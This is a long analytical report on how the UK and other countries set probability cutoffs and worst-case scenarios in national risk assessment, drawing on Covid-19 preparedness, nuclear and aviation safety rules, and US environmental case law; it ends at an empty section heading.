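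Hilton also argued that gaps in the assessment had led Britain to concentrate on influenza before Covid-19. The probability cutoff is a poor explanation for that failure, because the Cabinet Office's 2019 assessment included emerging infectious disease, which had therefore passed the test. As Hilton pointed out, the government's published estimate for such diseases was up to 100 deaths, and officials planned for a much milder outbreak than Covid-19.

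## The reasonable worst case and what the pandemic showed

Even when officials include a risk in the British assessment, they leave out its most extreme versions. They choose its reasonable worst-case scenario only "once highly unlikely variations have been discounted", according to the 2020 register, which Hilton quoted. This exclusion works as a second cutoff, but it has no number, unlike the rule of one chance in 100,000 a year, and each department applies it to its own risks.

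### How officials choose the worst case

The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee's *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) described the choice of scenario as a subjective judgement, somewhere between the most likely outcome and the worst that could happen. Those two can be very far apart, and the definition does not specify where between them a department should set its scenario.

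Suppose that over the next five years a disease has a 10 per cent chance of killing at least 100 people, a 1 per cent chance of killing at least 10,000 and a 0.05 per cent chance of killing at least a million. Even the last probability is about ten times the admission cutoff. But the matrix will show the disease as a fairly likely and fairly small emergency if officials choose an outbreak with 100 deaths as the reasonable worst case, and as a rare catastrophe if they choose one with a million.

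The second cutoff can also fall at different probabilities for different risks. If a pandemic much worse than the one in the 2026 register had a 2 per cent chance of occurring over five years, it would score 3 out of 5 for likelihood as a separate entry. But officials could leave it out as a "highly unlikely" version of a risk already on the list. Hilton found it unclear how officials kept the scenarios comparable when each had a different likelihood.

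Planners have practical reasons for using one scenario per risk. In January 2021 the Cabinet Office commissioned an outside review of the 2019 method, which led to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*. The Academy found that the method seemed to assume that one scenario per risk would let officials compare very different emergencies and work out how much of each capability the country needed. It also seemed to assume that local planners could adapt the scenario to their area and, most importantly, that a country prepared for a severe version of an emergency could also manage milder, more probable ones.

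That last assumption is reasonable when the versions differ only in size. A hospital that can treat 1,000 casualties from an explosion can treat 100. The assumption is weaker when the versions differ in kind, because a milder emergency may need something that the plan for the severe one lacks. The Academy warned that different forms of a risk can require different responses, and that a single scenario can hide the cumulative risk from all the others.

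### What the health service could plan for

Officials have also set aside some versions of a risk because they seemed impossible to prepare for. In 2011 the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson told a House of Commons committee how planners had chosen their pandemic influenza scenario, in testimony that Hilton quoted. The true worst case was a bird flu that spread between people and killed 60 per cent of those who caught it. Ferguson said planners considered this "almost unpreparable for". They used the 1918 Spanish flu instead, because the National Health Service (NHS) could reasonably plan for it at a reasonable cost.

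In 2017, when Britain had about 66 million people, the official scenario was that up to half of them would fall ill and up to 750,000 would die. If the same number caught a virus that killed 60 per cent of those infected, about 20 million would die. The comparison is rough, since such a deadly virus might spread less easily, but it indicates how much a planning limit can leave out.

A planning limit is sensible for some purposes. The NHS cannot keep enough beds for 33 million patients, and a target that no hospital could meet would be of little use to hospital managers. Hilton objected that officials then used the scenarios as if they were objective measures of danger, to compare risks and set planning assumptions. A minister who sees the influenza entry on the matrix can't tell that it partly reflects the capacity and budget of the health service.

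Hilton recommended a practice from the private sector, where some companies write two scenarios for each risk. One describes the damage if nobody took precautions, and the companies use it to compare risks. The other describes the damage that would remain after precautions, and executives must decide whether to accept that damage. With two scenarios, officials could have recorded the bird flu as a danger and stated openly that they were not preparing for all of it.

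Hilton's other example is harder to interpret. The 2020 register's financial crisis scenario appeared to be ten times less likely and 10,000 times less harmful than the crisis in other government estimates. A reasonable worst case can be rarer than a typical crisis, but it should then be worse. The scoring method may explain the discrepancy. John Beddington, a former government chief scientific adviser, told the Lords committee that officials averaged the impact scores across several kinds of harm, and that the result was not meaningful. A crisis that ruined the economy but killed few people could therefore get a moderate overall score.

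### Two entries for disease

Before Covid-19, the government had two entries for new human diseases. The first, pandemic influenza, had been in the highest tier of national security risks since 2010. In the 2017 register, officials expected an influenza pandemic to kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people. The second, emerging infectious diseases, included new coronaviruses. In that scenario, several thousand people would fall ill and up to 100 would die. Officials gave both entries a likelihood score of 4 out of 5 over five years.

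Given those figures, it made sense to concentrate on influenza. The two emergencies had the same likelihood score, but influenza might kill 7,500 times as many people. The weak point was the estimate of 100 deaths for the other emergency. According to Hilton, officials based their estimates on fairly recent outbreaks, such as the 1918 influenza, SARS in 2002 and Ebola in 2013. The civil servants Hilton interviewed thought the 2017 figures were justifiable on the evidence of the time. But in 2016 the World Economic Forum had warned that a disease like SARS could kill tens of millions of people worldwide.

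The health department's plans followed the influenza scenario closely. Hilton found that the department's 2011 strategy contained little about slowing the spread of a disease, apart from isolating the sick and possibly closing schools, and did not discuss lockdowns. Hargreaves told the Lords committee that there had been "absolute consensus" that a pandemic would be influenza. Oliver Letwin, a former cabinet minister, called the focus on influenza "monomaniacal".

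The government tested its preparations for both diseases in 2016. Exercise Cygnus simulated an influenza pandemic, and its report concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe one. Exercise Alice simulated a large outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus. Participants asked for clarity about when to use quarantine and when to use self-isolation, instructions on protective equipment, and a plan for taking samples in the community. Officials published the estimate of up to 100 deaths a year after this exercise.

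The government confirmed the first British cases of Covid-19 on 31 January 2020, and the country went into lockdown on 23 March. Community testing stopped that month. Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity researcher, told the Lords committee that officials should have foreseen the need for community testing but had not expanded their own laboratories or brought in enough private ones. By 18 November 2021, Covid-19 was a recorded cause of 166,730 deaths.

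### Causes of the failure

Both diseases had passed the admission test, so the choice of scenario explains the failure better than the cutoff does. Neither the entry for emerging diseases nor the one for influenza covered a large coronavirus pandemic. Covid-19 killed more than 1,600 times as many people as the worst case in the entry for emerging diseases. Its toll, which lockdowns and vaccines had held down, was well inside the range for influenza. Planners had in that sense expected something worse, but they had no plan for a disease with different characteristics, against which mass testing and restrictions on contact would matter so much.

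An unstated judgement that a large coronavirus pandemic was unlikely may have contributed. Piers Millett, a biosecurity expert, told the committee that senior policymakers had reacted with "incredulity" to the idea that a disease could still kill millions of people. If officials considered such a pandemic and set it aside as highly unlikely, the second cutoff excluded it. But they may never have considered it for the register. The published entry covers only the small outbreak, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

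The planning limit mattered less in 2020 because the influenza it had excluded was far deadlier than Covid-19, and the scenario that remained was severe enough to cover Covid-19. It would matter a great deal in a pandemic that killed a large share of the people it infected, since nobody would have planned for deaths on that scale.

Some of the failure came from not acting on lessons, rather than from the assessment itself. Karen Reddin, a lecturer in disaster management who took part in Exercise Cygnus, said that Brexit had competed for the government's attention and that there had been a "lack of will" to apply the lessons. The Lords committee agreed that officials had not fully implemented them. A more accurate scenario would not have helped if the government had also failed to act on it.

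The pandemic is therefore much stronger evidence against planning for only one version of a risk than against using a numerical cutoff.

### Uncertain likelihoods and a short horizon

The Lords committee, which sat from October 2020, heard 85 witnesses and read part of the classified assessment. It found a bias against low-likelihood, high-impact risks. It wrote that for many risks, the highest plausible estimate of likelihood is at least ten times the lowest. This uncertainty is greatest where statistics are lacking, as with malicious attacks.

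Uncertainty of that size makes a position on the matrix hard to interpret. Each band in the middle of the current likelihood scale covers a factor of five, so a tenfold range always spans at least two bands. An accident with a chance between 0.15 and 1.5 per cent over five years could score 1, 2 or 3. The committee concluded that the matrix might mislead its users and give them false confidence. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, also cautioned ministers against using a risk's position to decide how much attention it deserved.

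The committee's other main criticism was of the two-year horizon, which the assessment then used for every risk. Hargreaves defended it, saying that officials could describe a risk in more detail over a short period, while a longer one added uncertainty about how the risk would develop. Vallance disagreed, telling the committee that a two-year outlook gives "the wrong answer". Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, added that some risks, especially technological ones, can change quickly from unlikely to likely. They called the speed of this change a risk's "velocity" and wanted officials to assess it too.

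A longer horizon would help with some rare risks more than others. A disaster with a constant annual chance of 1 in 1,000 has a 0.2 per cent chance of happening within two years and a 1.5 per cent chance within fifteen. Other constant risks also become more likely over the longer period, so their order hardly changes, though the higher figure may seem more worth acting on. Growing dangers, such as the new technologies that concerned Hilton, would move up the order and could rank high in a fifteen-year assessment.

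### Proposals to rely less on likelihood

The committee recommended a five-year horizon for the whole assessment, with an additional 15-year assessment for low-likelihood risks, chronic risks, the most significant risks and risks with unpredictable timing. It also wanted several scenarios for any risk that could take different forms. Three serving or former chief scientific advisers had supported this in their evidence. Beddington pointed to the enormous variation between the most probable, reasonable worst and very worst cases.

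The committee also recommended a second matrix plotting impact against vulnerability, which would highlight dangers the country had no defences against, however unlikely they were. The Academy went further and argued that likelihood should not be the main basis for setting priorities, because officials cannot estimate it confidently for every risk. It preferred comparing each risk's impact with the country's preparedness, and suggested testing such a matrix on several versions of a single risk.

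Neither matrix would have corrected the 2017 estimate for emerging diseases, because both still need an impact score. An outbreak with at most 100 deaths would have scored low on impact, however vulnerable the country was. Officials would first have had to write down a scenario in which a coronavirus killed many thousands of people. The proposal for several scenarios was therefore the most relevant to Covid-19.

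Another proposal was to group risks by how governments need to manage them, using categories that the German risk researcher Ortwin Renn named after figures in Greek myth. "Damocles" risks, such as a nuclear accident, have a high impact and a low probability. "Cyclops" risks also have a high impact, but their probability is very uncertain. An admission cutoff treats both kinds alike when the best estimate is low. But further research might greatly raise the estimate for a Cyclops risk, and would probably change the estimate for a Damocles risk much less.

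The committee complained that the assessment, with about 130 risks in 2019, was already too long to be useful, but it also asked for more scenarios and longer-term assessments. To reconcile these aims, it proposed organising most of the document around consequences that many emergencies share, and adding a short list of risks that have very severe consequences or need specialised plans. It did not propose a minimum probability for that list, and its recommendations for the assessment did not include lowering or abolishing the admission cutoff.

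### What the government changed

In its *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (March 2022), the UK Government agreed with the principle of these recommendations but adopted only some of them.

| Committee's proposal | Government's reply |
|---|---|
| several scenarios for a risk | agreed, where they would reduce uncertainty and where the harm and the response would differ |
| five-year horizon | agreed where appropriate, but two years for malicious risks |
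| 15-year assessment for low-likelihood and other risks | no commitment |
| impact-vulnerability matrix | would consider a greater focus on vulnerability |
| short list of very high-consequence risks | no commitment |
| Renn's categories | would consider them after the next assessment |
| scenarios in which one emergency sets off others | would hold exercises after the next assessment |

The government argued that its planning for shared consequences already gave some protection against unforeseen emergencies. It kept the shorter time horizon for attacks because it considered the uncertainty beyond two years unacceptably high. The changes it accepted made the assessment more detailed, but it was still considering some of the proposals to treat rare catastrophes separately and had not responded to others. The Academy reported that the government had also adopted many of its recommendations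 for the 2021–22 assessment.

Two years later, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry addressed the same weakness. Its *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, examined how well the country had prepared. It recommended a new approach that "moves away from a reliance on single reasonable worst-case scenarios" and has officials assess a range of scenarios for each kind of risk. According to the Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* response, the Inquiry also asked officials to consider both how to prevent an emergency and how to deal with its consequences.

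The inquiry had heard that a worst case can also mislead in the opposite direction. According to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, Mark Sedwill, the head of the civil service when the pandemic began, said the government had been slow to act and had focused too much in the first weeks on whether the reasonable worst case would happen, and too little on what was likely to happen. A range of scenarios would help with both problems, because ministers could see the probable course of an outbreak next to its extremes.

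In its January 2025 reply, the government agreed that planning should not rest "in isolation" on one scenario, and promised to mention variations and additional scenarios more prominently in future assessments. This was less than the inquiry had asked for, because officials could keep the reasonable worst case as the main scenario and describe the others as variations on it.

A different part of the reply may matter more for unlikely catastrophes. The UK Government (2025) gave the Cabinet Office a larger role in preparing for any risk whose impact the assessment rates as catastrophic, although the department that owns the risk keeps its responsibility. The criterion is impact alone, so even a very unlikely catastrophe can qualify. But the risk must already be in the assessment, and its official scenario must be severe enough to be rated catastrophic. The scenario in the 2017 entry for emerging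 diseases would not have been.

Government auditors were still criticising the method in 2026. On 12 March, Mfon Akpan of the National Audit Office told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee that a reasonable worst case does not provide a full set of scenarios for extreme circumstances (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2026). She thought the government handled familiar risks such as flooding very well but struggled with variable or novel ones. Her colleague Sian Jones said officials had adapted the influenza plan quickly in 2020 but had to catch up because Covid-19 behaved differently. She said they might have made other decisions with a more specific plan.

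The 2026 register's pandemic entry is for an unknown pathogen, so it would now cover a new coronavirus, but it still describes only one size of outbreak.

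## Cutoffs in other countries and in safety regulation

Britain seems unusual in having set a minimum probability for its national risk assessment. The Dutch, Swiss and German likelihood scales have no lower limit, and American officials chose the events in their 2011 assessment largely by their consequences. Numerical cutoffs are more common in safety regulation, where they usually apply to one facility or machine. Some determine which accidents engineers must study, and others how much risk a regulator will accept.

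### Likelihood scales with no lower limit

Members of the European Union must prepare a national risk assessment every three years, according to Pursiainen and Rød's *National disaster risk assessments in Europe*. In the Netherlands, the National Network of Safety and Security Analysts (ANV) is responsible for the assessment. Its seven core organisations include the public health institute and both intelligence services. The official method, ANV's *Leidraad risicobeoordeling Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022), has five likelihood classes. The lowest, "very unlikely", covers anything with a chance under 0.05 per cent over five years, or about 1 in 10,000 a year.

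Where the data allow, Dutch analysts divide this class further. The lowest subclass covers chances under 0.01 per cent over five years, about 1 in 50,000 a year, and has no lower limit. A scenario at the British cutoff has a chance of about 0.005 per cent over five years, so it would fall in this subclass and get a score like any other.

The analysts also record a lower and an upper bound for each likelihood to show how uncertain they are or how much the experts disagree. Readers can see whether a "very unlikely" scenario could be ten times more likely than estimated. An official applying a cutoff would have to decide which of the three figures to compare with it, and the 2019 British criteria do not specify one.

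Switzerland sorts events into eight classes by their average frequency. The lowest is for events rarer than once in 30,000 years. The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *National Risk Analysis Methodology* (2026) describes these as very rare even worldwide, but says they cannot be fully ruled out for Switzerland. In slides on the German method, Gebbeken gave five classes, the lowest for events that happen less than once in 10,000 years, which is also the Dutch boundary.

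The Dutch and Swiss methods do not use percentages for deliberate attacks. Dutch analysts judge whether an attack is conceivable and whether there are signs that somebody is planning it. They then move it up a class if the target is poorly protected, or down a class if it is well protected. Swiss experts give each attack a plausibility score from 1 to 5, based on the attackers' intent and ability and the attack's feasibility. They plot attacks on a separate diagram because they do not think these scores can be compared with the frequencies of accidents. British officials put attacks and accidents on one scale.

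A likelihood estimate can also go out of date between assessments. The Dutch estimates cover five years from early 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine. The analysts thought the war had made several of their scenarios more likely, including the temporary occupation of an EU country, but they did not rescore them because that would have required new sessions with experts. In June 2026 the Dutch government's *Internationale veiligheidsstrategie 2026-2030* (2026) still treated the assessment as part of the framework for the whole government. If an assessment uses a cutoff, an outdated estimate could exclude a scenario until the next assessment, rather than just put it in the wrong place on the matrix.

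### How unlikely scenarios still drop out

A lowest likelihood class with no lower limit helps only with scenarios that analysts choose to assess. Dutch analysts choose theirs from existing studies, recent crises and experts' suggestions. They call a conceivable but less plausible scenario a "wildcard". The consequences of many wildcards are very uncertain, though the analysts generally expect them to be severe. ANV's *National Risk Assessment of the Kingdom of the Netherlands 2022* (2023) describes wildcards only in words, without scores for likelihood or impact. This is better than leaving them out, because planners at least learn that the dangers exist, but planners cannot compare them with the scenarios on the risk matrix.

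Under the British criteria, officials can push a danger below the cutoff by dividing it into narrow scenarios. The Dutch method avoids this problem because analysts estimate the likelihood of a whole cluster of scenarios with similarly serious effects. For example, they would estimate the chance that a certain kind of terrorist group murders any well-known Dutch person, rather than the chance that a particular group murders a particular celebrity in a particular place.

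Swiss officials select a hazard for detailed analysis if it has already caused a disaster in Switzerland, if it has caused major damage abroad and could plausibly do so at home, or if it has the potential to cause a disaster. The last criterion is broad enough to include a solar storm or an attack with a radiological bomb. However, in the latest edition, officials removed attacks on trains carrying dangerous goods because they thought existing precautions had made such attacks implausible, though they gave no probability.

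Swiss officials also exclude the worst versions of the hazards they select. They outline three versions of each hazard, "significant", "major" and "extreme", but score only the major one. The major earthquake has a magnitude of about 6.5, and the extreme one about 7.0. By definition, an extreme event would be catastrophic for the whole country and is "barely conceivable". The Federal Office for Civil Protection argued that the huge potential damage from such events could distort priorities without helping anyone to plan.

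That argument is doubtful for some of the office's examples. In the major version of an electricity shortage, supply falls by 30 per cent and the authorities manage with quotas and bans on certain uses. In the extreme version, supply falls by 40 per cent and they have to shut down parts of the network for four weeks. Hospitals and water companies would need to prepare differently for shutdowns than for quotas, so planners would benefit from studying both. The Swiss approach is still more open than the British one, because officials have to write down an extreme version before they set it aside.

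The Swiss scales can also understate a catastrophe that does get a score. Experts may give a specific number of deaths or only a range. Officials convert a range into a typical value to express the damage in francs. For the top range, more than 10,000 deaths, the typical value is 17,000. If experts gave only the range for a disaster that killed a million people, officials would count less than 2 per cent of the deaths.

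The US Department of Homeland Security's *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011) selected events mainly by their consequences. The minimum was $100 million in direct economic losses for earthquakes, floods, hurricanes and wildfires, and one death for a dam failure. Some events, such as the deliberate crash of an aircraft into a building, had no minimum because public fear could make even a small attack nationally important. The published account includes no minimum probability.

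However, the department warned that where the assessment relied on historical data, it might not adequately capture unlikely events with severe consequences, especially industrial and technological accidents. Fifty years of records will almost certainly not include an accident that happens once in 10,000 years, so an average based on them leaves that accident out. An assessment with no cutoff can therefore still miss rare catastrophes if its records are too short. In 2016 the department commissioned a new method, which RAND published as *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization* (2018).

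Norway's civil protection directorate also emphasises consequences. Its *Analyses of Crisis Scenarios 2019* covers catastrophic events that the directorate thinks the country should be prepared for.

### Cutoffs for what engineers must study

One of the lowest official cutoffs comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Its rules for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground store for nuclear waste in New Mexico, require an assessment of how the waste might escape over 10,000 years. Analysts need not consider events with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in that time. Spread evenly over the period, this is an annual chance of 1 in 100 million:

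1/10,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1/100,000,000

Like the British rule, this cutoff determines which events analysts study, regardless of severity. It is a thousand times lower because the waste stays dangerous for so long. An event with an annual chance of 1 in 100,000 has almost a 10 per cent chance of happening at least once in 10,000 years. If the EPA had used the British figure, analysts could have ignored such events.

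The length of the assessment period also matters when a cutoff is annual. For the proposed repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the EPA expressed the cutoff as 1 in 100 million a year and extended the assessment to a million years. Over that time, an event just below the cutoff has about a 1 per cent chance of happening, a hundred times the cutoff the EPA had used for a 10,000-year assessment.

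The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, has a cutoff for external hazards such as an explosion at a nearby chemical works. Under its guidance, plant designers must allow for such an accident if its annual chance of causing a radioactive release above federal dose guidelines is about 1 in 10 million or more. Where the data are poor, the NRC accepts a cautious estimate of 1 in a million if there are good reasons to think the true chance is lower.

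The NRC's figure combines the chance of the explosion with the chance that it causes a serious release. If the chemical works explodes once in 1,000 years on average, and one explosion in 10,000 would cause such a release, the combined chance is 1 in 10 million a year, so the designers must consider the explosion. If the plant were better protected, so that only one explosion in a million would cause a release, they could leave the explosion out, even though it would be just as likely to happen.

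The British criteria allow a scenario to be excluded solely because it is rare. A 2009 standard from two American engineering societies, ASME and the American Nuclear Society, uses the same number as the British cutoff but adds a condition. One of its tests lets analysts drop an external hazard if the event that the plant was designed to withstand has an annual chance under 1 in 100,000 and would also have less than a 1 in 10 chance of damaging the reactor core. A rare hazard that would probably destroy the core fails this test and stays in the analysis.

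### Limits on the risk that regulators accept

Aviation regulators require any failure that would be catastrophic for an airliner, such as the loss of all flight controls, to be "extremely improbable". They define this as an average chance of no more than about one in a billion per flight-hour. Manufacturers must still study rarer failures, because they have to work out how each system could fail and how bad the effects would be before they can show that the design meets the limit.

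European guidance explains how regulators arrived at one in a billion. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and roughly a tenth of these accidents resulted from failures in the aircraft's systems. The regulators assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and shared the risk equally among them:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

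The limit of one in a billion applies to one type of failure during one hour of flight, so it cannot be compared directly with an annual chance for a whole country. If a fleet of airliners flies ten million hours a year, a failure exactly at the limit has about a 1 per cent chance of occurring somewhere in the fleet each year, which is a thousand times the British admission cutoff of 1 in 100,000.

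Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation also sets figures for acceptable risk, but they apply to the annual chance that an accident at a nuclear site kills a given person outside it. The upper figure is 1 in 10,000 and the lower is 1 in a million. If the risk is between them, operators must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. Below 1 in a million, inspectors do not usually press for further improvements, though operators still have the same legal duty. The limit of 1 in 100,000 that Hilton compared with the admission cutoff falls between these figures.

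The regulator has separate targets for accidents that kill 100 or more people, because a limit on individual risk does not show how many people might die together. Suppose 50,000 people live near a plant, and each year there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident that kills them all. Each resident's annual risk of death from such an accident is then 1 in 100,000. Each would face the same risk if small, unrelated accidents killed one resident every two years on average. A limit on individual risk treats the two situations alike, but only the first could cause a national emergency.

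The engineer Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis for nuclear power, distinguished between these two ways of counting. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) describes his proposal to limit each person's risk of death from nuclear power to 1 in 10,000 a year. The design target was much lower, but the passage quoted in the paper states it inconsistently, as both 1 in 100 million and 0.1 deaths per million people, which is ten times higher. This discrepancy and the misplaced percentage sign in the British criteria suggest that small probabilities are easy to misstate.

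The two kinds of figure also apply at different stages. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual order of work, in which an organisation analyses a risk before deciding whether it is acceptable. Officials apply an admission cutoff before that analysis, when they may have only a rough guess at the probability.

Exceeding the two figures also has different consequences. If a reactor's risk is above the limit, the regulator can demand changes or refuse a licence. If a scenario's probability is above an admission cutoff, officials only have to assess it, and they may then decide to do nothing. A regulator may also accept a risk because the public gets electricity or air travel in return, but that reason doesn't apply to leaving an earthquake out of a risk assessment.

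According to Khlaaf and West, Starr thought that experts in a democracy should measure risks and let society's decision-makers judge which are tolerable. An admission cutoff can prevent that judgement, because ministers can't accept or reject the risk of a scenario that officials left out before anyone measured it.

### Practical elimination

Nuclear designers use a stricter test, called *practical elimination*, to exclude accidents from further consideration. It applies mainly to accidents that could release a large amount of radioactive material, or release it before people nearby had time to take shelter or leave. Under the standards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), designers can treat such an accident as practically eliminated if it is physically impossible or if they show with a high level of confidence that it is extremely unlikely.

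Operators of some reactors, for example, fill the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, with nitrogen to prevent a hydrogen explosion. Overheated fuel can produce hydrogen, but hydrogen needs oxygen to burn, so an explosion there is physically impossible as long as oxygen stays out. No comparable measure can rule out a sudden rupture of the steel vessel that holds the fuel. For that accident, designers have to rely on the second ground and show that a rupture is extremely unlikely, using evidence about the quality of the steel, the loads on it and the inspections that would find a crack before it grew.

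In its guidance, the IAEA warns designers not to claim practical elimination just because a calculated probability is below a general cutoff. The calculation might leave out a cause that nobody has thought of, or assume that safety systems fail independently when one flood could disable them all. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) points out that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes often cover a very broad range. If the best estimate for an accident were 1 in 10 million a year but the evidence also allowed 1 in 10,000, the case for calling it practically eliminated would be weak.

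Practical elimination puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to exclude an accident. If the evidence is poor, the accident stays in the safety analysis, and designers must provide a way to limit the damage. The British criteria of 2019 instead put the burden on whoever wanted to include an accident.

A government could apply a version of the nuclear rule to a few scenarios that would be catastrophic and have a plausible cause. Officials would then have to explain why they were confident that such a scenario was extremely unlikely before leaving it out of the risk assessment. They could not apply the rule to every imaginable disaster because a country, unlike a reactor, has no known design, no limited number of ways to fail catastrophically and no operator who must pay for the proof.

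### How the figures compare

| Setting | Figure | What the probability refers to | What the figure decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK national assessment, 2019 | 1 in 100,000 a year | an accident or natural hazard affecting the country | what officials assess |
| Dutch national assessment | no minimum; lowest class under about 1 in 10,000 a year | a cluster of similar scenarios | the score only |
| Swiss national assessment | no minimum; lowest class under 1 in 30,000 a year | the "major" version of a hazard | the score only |
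| German national assessment | lowest class under 1 in 10,000 a year | a scenario | the score |
| US national assessment, 2011 | none stated | a national-level event | nothing; officials used consequences |
| US nuclear waste | 1 in 10,000 over 10,000 years | an event affecting one repository | what analysts study |
| US reactors, nearby hazards | about 1 in 10 million a year | an accident causing a serious release at one plant | what designers must allow for |
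| Airliners | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | one type of catastrophic failure on one aircraft | what regulators accept |
| UK nuclear sites | 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year | the death of one person outside the site | what the regulator accepts |
| Practical elimination | no single figure | one type of severe reactor accident | what designers may set aside |

The figures are more consistent than they look, because some of the differences come from the units. The NRC's cutoff for nearby hazards is a hundred times lower than the British one, but it applies to a single plant, and the United States has roughly a hundred power reactors. If each faced one hazard exactly at the cutoff, the chance of a serious release somewhere in the country would be about 1 in 100,000 a year, which is about the same as the British cutoff. The waste rule also looks less strict when the probability is stated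 over the whole period that the assessment covers. It excludes events with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance over 10,000 years, whereas Britain's published cutoff in 2015 was 1 in 20,000 over five years.

The cutoffs are less consistent in how they treat severity. The NRC's figure applies only to accidents that would cause a serious release, and aviation regulators reserve one in a billion for catastrophic failures. The British cutoff is the same however many people would die. If a national chance of 1 in 100,000 a year is enough to justify studying a release from a single reactor, it is hard to see why a far deadlier scenario with a slightly lower chance should go unstudied.

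Officials could reply that a plant's operator studies a limited set of hazards at one site and pays for the work, while a government would have to consider every remote danger to a whole country. That is a good reason to keep the national list short, but a government can do so without setting a minimum probability. The American assessment of 2011 had 23 events and no stated minimum.

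## Legal duties to examine unlikely catastrophes

In the United States, citizens can sue a government agency for leaving an unlikely catastrophe out of an assessment. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to publish an environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment, such as licensing a nuclear power plant. An agency may approve a dangerous project, but it must first examine and disclose the dangers. For half a century, judges have therefore had to decide how unlikely a disaster must be before an agency may ignore it.

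NEPA requires an agency to consider only the effects of its own action. The planners of a dam must consider whether it might burst, for example, but NEPA doesn't require anyone to assess the risks facing the country as a whole.

### From the worst case to credible evidence

In 1978 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality issued rules for agencies that lacked information about a project's possible harms. If the information was important and an agency could not get it, or could get it only at an exorbitant cost, the agency had to provide a "worst case analysis." The rules set no minimum probability for the worst case, but the agency had to indicate how probable it was.

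In August 1983 the council published draft guidance under which a harm would have to pass an initial threshold of probability before the requirement applied. Some commenters objected that this would weaken the study of unlikely but severe harms, and the council withdrew the draft the following year.

It then replaced the worst-case requirement, explaining in the Federal Register (1986), the government's official journal, that the old rule could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation". Under the new rule, an agency still had to obtain missing information essential to its choice if the cost was not exorbitant. Otherwise it had to state that the information was missing, explain why it mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the possible harms using methods that scientists generally accept.

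Agencies had to include low-probability catastrophes among the harms they evaluated. Their analysis had to be supported by credible scientific evidence, avoid "pure conjecture" and stay within the "rule of reason", the courts' term for keeping an impact statement within the bounds of common sense. Agencies also had to report minority views that met the same scientific standard. They no longer had to state a probability, though the council encouraged them to do so when they had reliable figures.

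One commenter asked whether scientific credibility was the threshold for applying the rule. The council replied that credibility was the standard for the analysis and that missing information triggered the duty. The British criteria of 2019 make too little evidence a reason to put a scenario on the list of risks under review, whereas an American agency with the same gap in its knowledge had to fill the gap or describe it publicly.

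In *Federal Agency Treatment of Uncertainty in Environmental Impact Statements*, Weiss nevertheless interpreted the 1986 rule as a probability threshold. The wording partly supports this reading, since the rule covered only "reasonably foreseeable" harms, and it is hard to call a harm foreseeable without some idea of how likely it is. But the rule expressly counted low-probability catastrophes as foreseeable if the evidence was good enough, so any probability threshold in it must have been very low.

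The older requirement survived for a while in the western states. O'Meara (1989) reported in *Worst Case Analysis* that the federal appeals court there, the Ninth Circuit, still ordered agencies to analyse the worst case because it thought the duty came from earlier court rulings. The Supreme Court rejected that view later in 1989, in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*.

### "Remote and speculative"

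The courts had meanwhile developed their own test, under which an impact statement need not discuss harms that are "remote and speculative". This test is an admission cutoff with no numerical threshold. In late 1990 the commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked their staff to explore possible definitions of the phrase. Taylor (1991), in *Severe Accident Mitigation Design Alternatives for Certified Standard Designs*, offered no definition but promised that the staff would look for one while reviewing a new type of reactor.

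In a 1975 case reported by the Environmental Law Reporter (1975), a citizens' group emphasised how much damage the worst class of reactor accident could do, and accused the nuclear regulator of considering only how improbable it was. The judges refused to equate risk with either damage or probability alone, and upheld the regulator's statement because it had considered both.

The NRC had studied the risk of severe accidents at a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania but refused to consider design changes that would make such an accident less harmful. When a local group sued in *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC*, the NRC's lawyers argued that severe accidents were remote and speculative. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, rejected that argument in 1989 because the NRC itself had never made that finding. It had called the risk "small", which the judges did not accept as the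 same thing.

The judges also reasoned that risk is an accident's likelihood multiplied by the severity of its consequences, so the same accident is a greater risk near a city. Planners expected about seven million people to live within fifty miles of the Limerick plant by 2000. The NRC therefore could not dismiss the design changes with one general statement about all reactors. The NRC's staff published the missing review in August 1989 and reported no significant new information bearing on the plant's licence, and the NRC apparently did not change its decision.

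The judges based part of their ruling on the $50 million the NRC had spent on research into severe accidents. They thought that after funding this research, the NRC could hardly call such accidents too remote to consider. This inference is weak, because an agency may need to do research to find out whether a danger is negligible. If courts treat the research as an admission that the danger is not negligible, agencies have a reason not to start it.

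In the same case, the court let the NRC leave sabotage out of its assessment. The NRC had argued that nobody could yet estimate the probability of sabotage, and the group had not shown how to analyse it meaningfully. The British criteria of 2019 exempt attacks from the numerical test because attackers' behaviour is so hard to quantify, while in Pennsylvania the same difficulty kept sabotage out of the assessment.

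### Two rulings on terrorist attack

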